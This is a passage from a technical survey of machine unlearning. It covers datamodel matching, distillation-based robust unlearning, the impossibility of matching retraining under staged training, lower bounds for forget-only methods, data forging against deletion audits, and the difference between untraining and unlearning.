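Suppose the classifier for the two photographs has only two classes, so a loss of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of 4.6. Suppose also that the first photograph's weight on its own margin is 2.9, the second's is 6.8, and each adds 0.2 to the other's margin. The owner can now compute both missing targets. The predicted margins after removing both photographs are $4.6 - 2.9 - 0.2 = 1.5$ and $4.6 - 6.8 - 0.2 = -2.4$, which correspond to losses of 0.2 and 2.5.

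*Datamodel matching* replaces the gold outputs in oracle matching with these predictions:

1. Before any deletion request, train many networks on random subsets of the training data.
2. When a request arrives, draw a small sample of the retain set and combine it with the forget set.
3. For every example in this combined set, fit a datamodel for each class's logit and calculate $h(x)$.
4. Fine-tune the original model to minimise the squared difference between its logits and $h(x)$.

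An owner could skip the fine-tuning and subtract the datamodel weights from the original model's outputs whenever someone submits an input. Georgiev and colleagues tested this and found the corrected outputs were close to the gold models' outputs for almost all inputs. But the owner would have to keep the original model, which a deletion request may not allow, and would need a new datamodel for every new input.

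The effects that forgotten examples have on one another matter when the examples are related. Suppose each of ten nearly identical photographs adds 0.3 to the margins of all ten, including its own. Removing one photograph lowers each margin by 0.3, but removing all ten lowers each by 3. Using only each example's effect on itself worked just as well for random forget sets, but clearly worse for sets of related examples.

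Multiplying all the datamodel weights by about 0.9 improved the predictions slightly, probably because the datamodels were fit to networks trained on half the data. In a smaller training set, each example has fewer similar examples, so removing it has a larger effect.

### Results and the cost of the predictions

Georgiev and colleagues compared the methods by KLoM, the divergence between the margins of unlearned and gold models. Datamodel matching did almost as well as oracle matching and came close to full retraining, without reducing accuracy on retained or unseen images. It did better than gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set, SCRUB, and retraining for the same amount of time. Tuning favored the baselines, because Georgiev and colleagues chose the best baseline settings for each forget set but kept most of the settings for datamodel matching fixed.

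The nine CIFAR-10 forget sets included random sets of images and groups of related images. Georgiev and colleagues found the related groups by looking for the strongest patterns in the datamodel weights, so datamodels may predict the effect of removing these groups unusually well. A person's photographs might not form such a clear pattern.

The worst mismatches with the gold model were in the retain set. The original model had overfitted to those images, as a gold model would, and Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on a small sample partly undoes this overfitting.

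Their computing figures cover only the fine-tuning. The datamodels came from 20,000 networks, each trained on half the data, which took about as much computation as 10,000 full training runs. They report that 1,000 networks are enough for effective unlearning, or about 500 full runs. If each request takes 5% of the computation of a retraining run, the owner saves computation only after about 526 separate requests. An owner who can collect requests and retrain once for all of them would need far more requests. It is also unclear whether the datamodels would stay accurate over that many requests, because each round of unlearning moves the model further from the one they describe.

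TRAK, a faster approximation based on influence functions, reduced the computation needed for the datamodels by a factor of about 1,000. The models unlearned with TRAK were further from the gold model than those unlearned with regression-based datamodels, but closer than those from the earlier methods. The computation also grows with the number of classes, since each image needs a prediction for every class. Full ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a language model has many thousands of possible tokens, so Georgiev and colleagues expect to need new techniques for both.

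### More accurate attribution

Better predictions of the gold outputs should lead directly to better unlearning. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) greatly improved these predictions by differentiating through the whole training run. It works backwards through every update to calculate exactly how a slight change in each training example's weight would have changed a given output. When a random 1% of CIFAR-10 was removed, the predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the losses after retraining, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. The predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, because they rely on a linear approximation around the full training set.

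MAGIC also has a slightly different target, which is how one particular run, with its random seed fixed, would have ended without the data. Golatkar and colleagues similarly compared pairs of runs in 2019.

Ilyas and Engstrom suggest near-perfect unlearning as an application, but predicting each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Predicting one output for each of 100 forgotten and 2,000 retained images would take as much computation as 6,300 to 10,500 training runs. Predicting ten outputs per image, one for each CIFAR-10 class, would take ten times as much.

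*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward passes. Differentiation is linear, so one pass can measure the influence of the training data on any weighted combination of outputs. If many outputs depend on the data in similar ways, a few well-chosen combinations are enough to estimate the influence on each one. The paper's two algorithms outperformed other methods that used the same number of passes on a CIFAR-10 classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters. The paper lists unlearning among the uses for such predictions. Unlearning can also be used for attribution, as in *GUDA* (2026), which unlearns groups of images from an image generator to estimate how much each group contributed to the generator's output.

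### The same outputs with different weights

Even perfect predictions would only make the unlearned model's outputs match the gold model's. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether matching outputs is enough. They trained gold models and fine-tuned the original models to imitate them, so there was no prediction error.

In the first experiment, the original model was a language model with 100 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The gold model had the same design but was trained only on the English. In the second experiment, the original model had 300 million parameters and learned all four arithmetic operations, while the gold model learned only addition and subtraction.

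Each gold model then served as the teacher for two students. One started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher's output probabilities on the retained and the unwanted material, and their KL divergence from the teacher fell to nearly zero. This took much more training than a typical unlearning method uses; in the language experiment, it took a full pass through the English and Korean text.

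Finally, Lee and colleagues trained the gold model and both students on the unwanted material for 500 steps. For Korean, this was about 8 million tokens, or 0.8% of the Korean text in the original training data. They tried ten learning rates and, at each point in training, compared the models using the rate that restored the most ability. The student that started from the original weights recovered Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the gold model learned them. The student that started from random weights was about as slow as the gold model.

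A small invented network shows how this can happen even if the outputs match perfectly. Suppose the output for an input $x$ is $w_1 w_2 x$, and unlearning has left the weights at $(4, 0)$, so $w_1$ keeps its value from before unlearning but no longer affects the output. A gold model that never learned the task has weights of $(0.1, 0)$. Both models output zero for every input. If both are then trained to output 1 for $x = 1$, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01, the gradient for $w_2$ is proportional to $w_1$, so one step raises the first model's output to 0.16 and the second's to 0.0001.

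Matching outputs may still be enough if the model's owner only answers queries, but not if other people can train the weights, because an unusually short relearn time would be evidence that the forgotten examples were once in the training data.

### Starting from damaged or random weights

The slow student suggests a remedy: unlearning with an ordinary method, then training a randomly initialised network to imitate the unlearned model. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods. The new networks resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, and some came close to the gold model. How well they resisted depended on how thoroughly the teacher had unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher that had unlearned least still answered 6.8% of the unwanted problems correctly, compared with 1.3% for a better one, and its student relearned faster.

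Training a new network in this way takes about as long as retraining. Its main advantage is that it needs less labelling. To retrain without dangerous knowledge, a developer has to find every relevant document in the training data, whereas these unlearning methods needed labels for less than 0.01% of it. After a deletion request, the owner already knows which examples to leave out, so this advantage largely disappears.

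A version called UNDO takes less computation because it only partly destroys the unlearned model before repairing it. The owner multiplies the weights by $1-\alpha$, adds random noise in proportion to $\alpha$, and trains the damaged network to imitate the undamaged one. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a retrained model and used 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining. Oracle matching saves much more, about 95%, when only the outputs have to match.

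UNDO was less successful on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, from which Lee and colleagues removed knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 55% to 49% at $\alpha = 0.25$ and to 25%, no better than guessing, at $\alpha = 0.6$. Because their computation was limited, they repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train it, and they expect that a developer with more computation would do better.

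In a personal essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, Lee goes further and suspects that no method using little compute can robustly remove a capability from an ordinary trained network. Lee argues that training makes the same weights support many capabilities, so truly removing one means rebuilding much of the network, and the compute required grows with how much has to change.

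This is plausible for Korean, which made up half of the original model's training data. A hundred photographs out of 50,000 change a network far less, so the weights may need only a small correction. The kernel-based shift of 2020 achieved good relearn times, which suggests that a small correction can be enough, though only for pretrained networks and small datasets.

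## Whether exact retraining is a well-defined target

Datamodel matching and the scrubbing functions all aim at the gold model, so they assume that the retain set and the training procedure determine that model. This is reasonable for a classifier trained in one run on shuffled images. But developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on examples of safe behaviour, and the order of the stages affects the final weights. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that a method that uses only the forget set therefore cannot reach the gold model for every order of the stages.

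### The same data in a different order

In the earlier two-weight example, the retain example has output $w_1$ and target 1, and the forget example has output $w_1 + w_2$ and target 3. Suppose that training now handles one example per stage, and that each stage moves the weights the shortest distance that fits its example. Starting from $(0,0)$, the two orders give different models:

| Training | Weights | Output on retain example | Output on forget example |
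|---|---|---|---|
| Retain, then forget | $(2, 1)$ | 2 | 3 |
| Forget, then retain | $(1, 1.5)$ | 1 | 2.5 |
| Retain only (gold) | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 |

Gradient ascent on the forget example pushes the model's output on that example away from 3. The first model's output is exactly 3, so the gradient is zero and the model never changes. With a learning rate of 0.05, the second model's error on the forget example grows by a fifth at each step. After eight steps its output on that example is 0.85, just past the gold value of 1, but its output on the retain example has fallen from 1 to 0.18. Neither model reaches $(1,0)$, however many steps are taken.

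Yu and colleagues prove a general version for ridge regression with more weights than examples. Each stage minimises

$$\|Xw - y\|^2 + \mu\|w - w_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

where $w_{\text{prev}}$ is the result of the previous stage. One model trains on dataset $A$ and then $B$, the other on $B$ and then $A$. Both then undergo gradient ascent on the same $k$ forget examples, with inputs $X_f$ and learning rate $\eta$. The forget labels change both models' weights by the same amount, so they cancel when one model is subtracted from the other. If $\Delta_0$ is the difference between the two sets of weights before unlearning, the difference after $t$ steps is

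$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}X_f^T X_f$$

The part of $\Delta_0$ orthogonal to the forget inputs stays constant. The other part, $P\Delta_0$, grows exponentially. If the inputs come at random from continuous distributions, $P\Delta_0$ is not zero, and a large enough test set reveals it. After enough steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs is at least

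$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\|P\Delta_0\|^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

Here $\rho$ is a positive growth rate, and $\sigma$ measures how sensitive the test outputs are to changes in the forget directions. If both models were within an average squared distance $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model, the average squared distance between them would be at most $4\varepsilon$. The bound eventually exceeds $4\varepsilon$, so at least one of them must be farther than $\varepsilon$ from that retrained model.

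However, gradient ascent ruins any model if it runs long enough, so eventual divergence matters little to an owner who stops after a few steps. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and tested experimentally how early the divergence appears.

### Four orders of fine-tuning

They took five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each in four stages. Three stages taught instruction following, facts about fictitious authors, and mathematical reasoning, always in that order. The other stage taught the models to refuse unsafe requests, and it came first, second, third or last depending on the version. The refusals were the forget set. Without them, every version goes through the same three stages in the same order, so the four versions of each model share one gold model.

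Yu and colleagues unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent and two variants of it. Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the update on a response as the response's probability falls relative to its probability under the original model. SimNPO also weakens the update as the probability falls, but doesn't use the original model for comparison.

After one epoch, the four versions differed in how much their accuracy had changed on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Under gradient ascent, the gap between the best and worst orders was more than 20 percentage points for four of the five base models, and 57 points for the smaller Qwen model.

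Unlearning was usually slowest when the refusal stage had come last, which Yu and colleagues call the *recency effect*. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals first and by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. The effect appeared in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and algorithm. (The paper mentions one exception, but its table shows two, both for Qwen models with SimNPO.)

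The two-weight example suggests part of the reason. A model that has just fitted the forget set has almost no gradient on that set, so ascent starts slowly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some versions of the Llama models began with nearly identical predictions and still diverged.

The training order also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. Yu and colleagues taught Llama 3.2 3B two phrasings of each of 40 unsafe answers, along with a refusal, in six orders, and then applied unlearning to one phrasing. Only that phrasing became less likely in four of the orders, while both became less likely in the other two.

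These experiments compare the versions only with one another, so they don't measure how far each one is from a retrained model. Ordinary variation between training runs may explain some of the spread, but probably not an effect as consistent as the recency effect.

### Which methods the result covers

Yu and colleagues study *local* unlearning methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. They explicitly exclude methods that use the retain set, methods that change the original training, and certified methods that need more access to the model or data. The usual Newton step, Fisher forgetting, the kernel-based shift, SCRUB and datamodel matching all use the retain set, so the result does not apply to them.

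Yu and colleagues describe an "impossibility triangle" for local methods, in which an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: it needs only forget-set gradients, it works without knowing the order of training, and it matches retraining. If a method also uses retained data, the model's owner has to keep and process that data, which takes substantial resources for a large language model. The other option Yu and colleagues see is to stop trying to match retraining, which would mean judging unlearning by something other than a retrained model. Their proof covers only gradient ascent, so extending the triangle to every local method is plausible but unproven.

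Using the retain set does not guarantee success either. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) examines methods that alternate ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set. The two sets are statistically related, so raising the loss on one also affects the other. In logistic regression, where the retrained model is easy to compute, these methods can move the original model steadily further from the retrained one.

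Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?*, start from one trained model and process the same deletion requests in different orders, which can produce different final models. The gold model depends only on the data that remains after all the deletions, so these differing models cannot all match it exactly. If each update brings differing models closer together, the earliest requests affect the final model least.

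### The same model from different data

In the work of Yu and colleagues, the same data produces different models. Radić and colleagues study the reverse case, where different datasets can produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion, as in their earlier threshold example. A forget-only method receives only the model and the forget set, so it must draw its answer from the same distribution for all of these datasets.

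Two datasets can produce the same support vector machine but require retrained models that are arbitrarily far apart. Suppose a two-weight classifier must give every positive example a score of at least 1, using the shortest possible weight vector. The forget example is at $(0.1, 0)$ in both datasets, and the retained example is at $(0.1, 0.1)$ in the first and $(0.1, -0.1)$ in the second. Training on either dataset gives the weights $(10, 0)$. Retraining without the forget example gives $(5, 5)$ for the first and $(5, -5)$ for the second, which are 10 units apart. Moving all the examples ten times closer to the origin increases the gap to 100.

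Radić and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on how well any forget-only method can do. Suppose $N$ datasets produce the same model, but their retrained models are at least $\Delta$ apart after the same deletion. To resemble retraining in every case, the method's single output distribution must put some probability near each of the $N$ retrained models. The regions around these models do not overlap, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1. It follows that

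$$\varepsilon \ge \ln N + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\ln(1-u)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$, which is related to KL divergence but gives more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under one distribution than the other. The unlearned model is compared with the retrained model after the unlearning method has processed an empty request, which may add noise. $u$ is the probability that this noise moves the retrained model by more than some distance smaller than $\Delta/2$. With 100 datasets, $\alpha = 2$ and $u = 5\%$, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 4.5, whereas exact unlearning would give zero. The noise must be limited because otherwise a method that always returned the same useless model would have a perfect score.

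### What the owner would have to store

A method can avoid this bound if the model contains enough extra information about its training data. Radić and colleagues calculate how much is needed for several learning methods, including ridge regression on examples that each belong to one category.

Suppose a category has equal numbers of examples labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Its fitted weight is zero, whether there is one example of each label or three. With a penalty of 1, deleting one positive example and retraining gives a weight of $-1/(1+1) = -0.5$ in the first case and $-1/(5+1) \approx -0.17$ in the second. The retrained weight depends on the number of examples, which can't be inferred from the original weight of zero.

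Radić and colleagues build datasets of $n$ examples from such categories, with random counts. All the fitted weights are zero, so the ordinary model contains no information about which of these datasets produced it. A model that supports forget-only unlearning must contain at least

$$\frac{n}{8}\big[\ln 3 - h(\beta) - \beta\ln 2\big]$$

nats, where $\beta$ (at most 2/3) limits the chance of missing the retrained model, and $h(\beta) = -\beta\ln\beta - (1-\beta)\ln(1-\beta)$. If the method never misses, this comes to about 0.14 nats per training example.

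For ridge regression, storing the right records solves the problem. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) trains only a final linear layer on features from a fixed network. The server stores two sums over the training data, $X^TX$ and $X^TY$, where $Y$ holds the targets. In the example with categories, the first sum contains the missing counts. To delete an example, the server subtracts its contribution from both sums and solves for the weights again. The result equals full retraining, regardless of the order of additions and deletions. The forget-set-only version of the Newton step also works because its owner has stored the full Hessian.

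Radić and colleagues' bounds apply to guarantees that must hold for every dataset, so a forget-only method may still work well on a particular network and request. Large networks also memorise a good deal of their training data without anyone intending it. Whether an unlearning method could use that memorised information is an open question.

### Which retrained model to compare with

Even an owner who can retrain has to choose how to do it. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of reference "somewhat arbitrary", and their KLoM measure allows the reference to be any useful model that never depended on the forget set. It could be trained with a different algorithm or combine several networks. Many targets would then be acceptable, and choosing one as the gold model is partly a convention.

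In the earlier example of fitting a mean, the retrained weight is 1.06 if training stops early and 2 if it converges. Neither depends on the deleted 10, so either would be safe to release. If the owner normally stops early, an observer who sees a weight of 2 might suspect a deletion, but would learn nothing about the deleted number. Golatkar and colleagues allowed for either choice in 2019 by letting the certificate $S_0$ be any function that does not depend on the forget set.

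This freedom weakens the objection from staged training, since models with different histories could have different acceptable targets. But the owner should choose the reference before seeing the results, because someone who searches through many references afterwards might find one that happens to resemble a poorly unlearned model.

Xu and Strohmer raise the more practical problem that a definition based on a retrained model is hard to audit when nobody has trained that model. An auditor can test their mutual-information criterion without retraining, but a model that has forgotten nothing can meet it, as the earlier example with cats and dogs showed.

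### Whether weights can prove deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, make a more radical objection. If training could have produced the same weights with or without an example, those weights count as both learned and unlearned. A model's owner could therefore claim to have deleted the example without changing the model.

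Suppose someone withdraws the 3 from the dataset $\{1, 2, 3, 10\}$. Training had used a batch containing 1 and 3, whose average gradient is $w - 2$. A batch containing only the 2 has the same gradient, so the owner can rewrite the training log as if the 3 had never been used. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging* and show that larger batches make it easier, because the variance of a batch's average gradient is inversely proportional to the batch size, so large batches from the same source produce nearly the same update.

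Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on handwritten digits. For each update that had used a particular image, they drew random batches without it and kept the one that came closest to reproducing the update. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the logged ones by about $10^{-6}$. The error stayed below $10^{-4}$ even when they drew the replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the training set. They conclude that neither the final weights nor a log of training can prove deletion, and that an owner can prove only that they ran a particular algorithm.

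Forging is a strong argument against judging unlearning by one set of weights, but a weaker one against the gold model as a target. Golatkar and colleagues compare probability distributions, and a fixed training algorithm with a fixed way of drawing batches produces a definite distribution of results on the retain set. Thudi and colleagues reply that forging can reproduce a whole distribution too, but this requires the owner to choose batches in an unusual way. The target is well defined if its definition includes the rules for drawing batches, though the owner must still prove that they followed those rules.

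Forging may also be easier to detect than the 2021 experiments suggested. An auditor who repeats a training step on different hardware gets slightly different weights because of rounding, so some error is normal. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured this normal error for several kinds of network in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). Existing forgeries left errors often several orders of magnitude larger, so a careful auditor would notice them.

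Exact forgeries seem much harder to make. In simple networks, infinitely many batches can produce the same gradient, but a forger needs one made of valid images with valid labels. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the data that could forge a given update to within an error of $\epsilon$ becomes vanishingly rare as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

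These defences work only if the auditor can inspect a detailed training log. Someone who sees only the final model still cannot tell whether the owner honoured a deletion request. *zkUnlearner* (2025) offers the kind of solution that Thudi and colleagues call for. Its framework is designed to resist forging and uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data.

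### Removing examples and removing what they taught

Retraining without the forget set can be well defined and still be the wrong goal. Suppose a developer finds 100 documents about making a weapon and puts them in the forget set, but the training data contains 1,000 more. A model retrained without those 100 still learns how to make the weapon from the others, and an unlearned model that matches it retains that knowledge.

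Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining from unlearning. The target of untraining is a model retrained without the forget set. In unlearning, in their sense, the forget set is treated as a sample of some behaviour or concept, and the target is a model retrained without *any* example of it. They illustrate the difference with a forget set of two circles and a star, taken from a dataset with many circles and few stars. After untraining, the model still recognises the circles, because many others remain in the training data, but it gets the star wrong. After unlearning, it recognises neither shape.

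A model trained with differential privacy needs almost no change to untrain a single example, but could need a large change to unlearn the concept behind it. The two goals can also conflict, because the bound of Polat and colleagues limits how badly a model can perform on deleted data while staying close to the retrained model.

The two goals also need different tests. Membership inference is a poor test of whether a dangerous skill is gone, since a model can respond to the forgotten documents as it would to unseen text and still answer questions about everything in them. Methods designed for one goal can also fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods designed for untraining worked poorly when the model owner had found only some of the corrupted data.

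Researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning", but Triantafillou and colleagues argue that these terms are too vague, because removing a few examples may change nothing, affect only those examples, or remove a whole concept. In each of their own definitions, the target is a retrained model. The two targets are the same if the forget set contains every example of the concept.

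For a deletion request, untraining is the natural goal, since the person is withdrawing only their own data, not everything similar to it. For a dangerous skill, the target is harder to specify because the developer may not be able to find every relevant example. Some abilities have no clear set of examples, so Triantafillou and colleagues exclude them from their definition. An image classifier, for example, learns to detect edges from almost every picture it sees.
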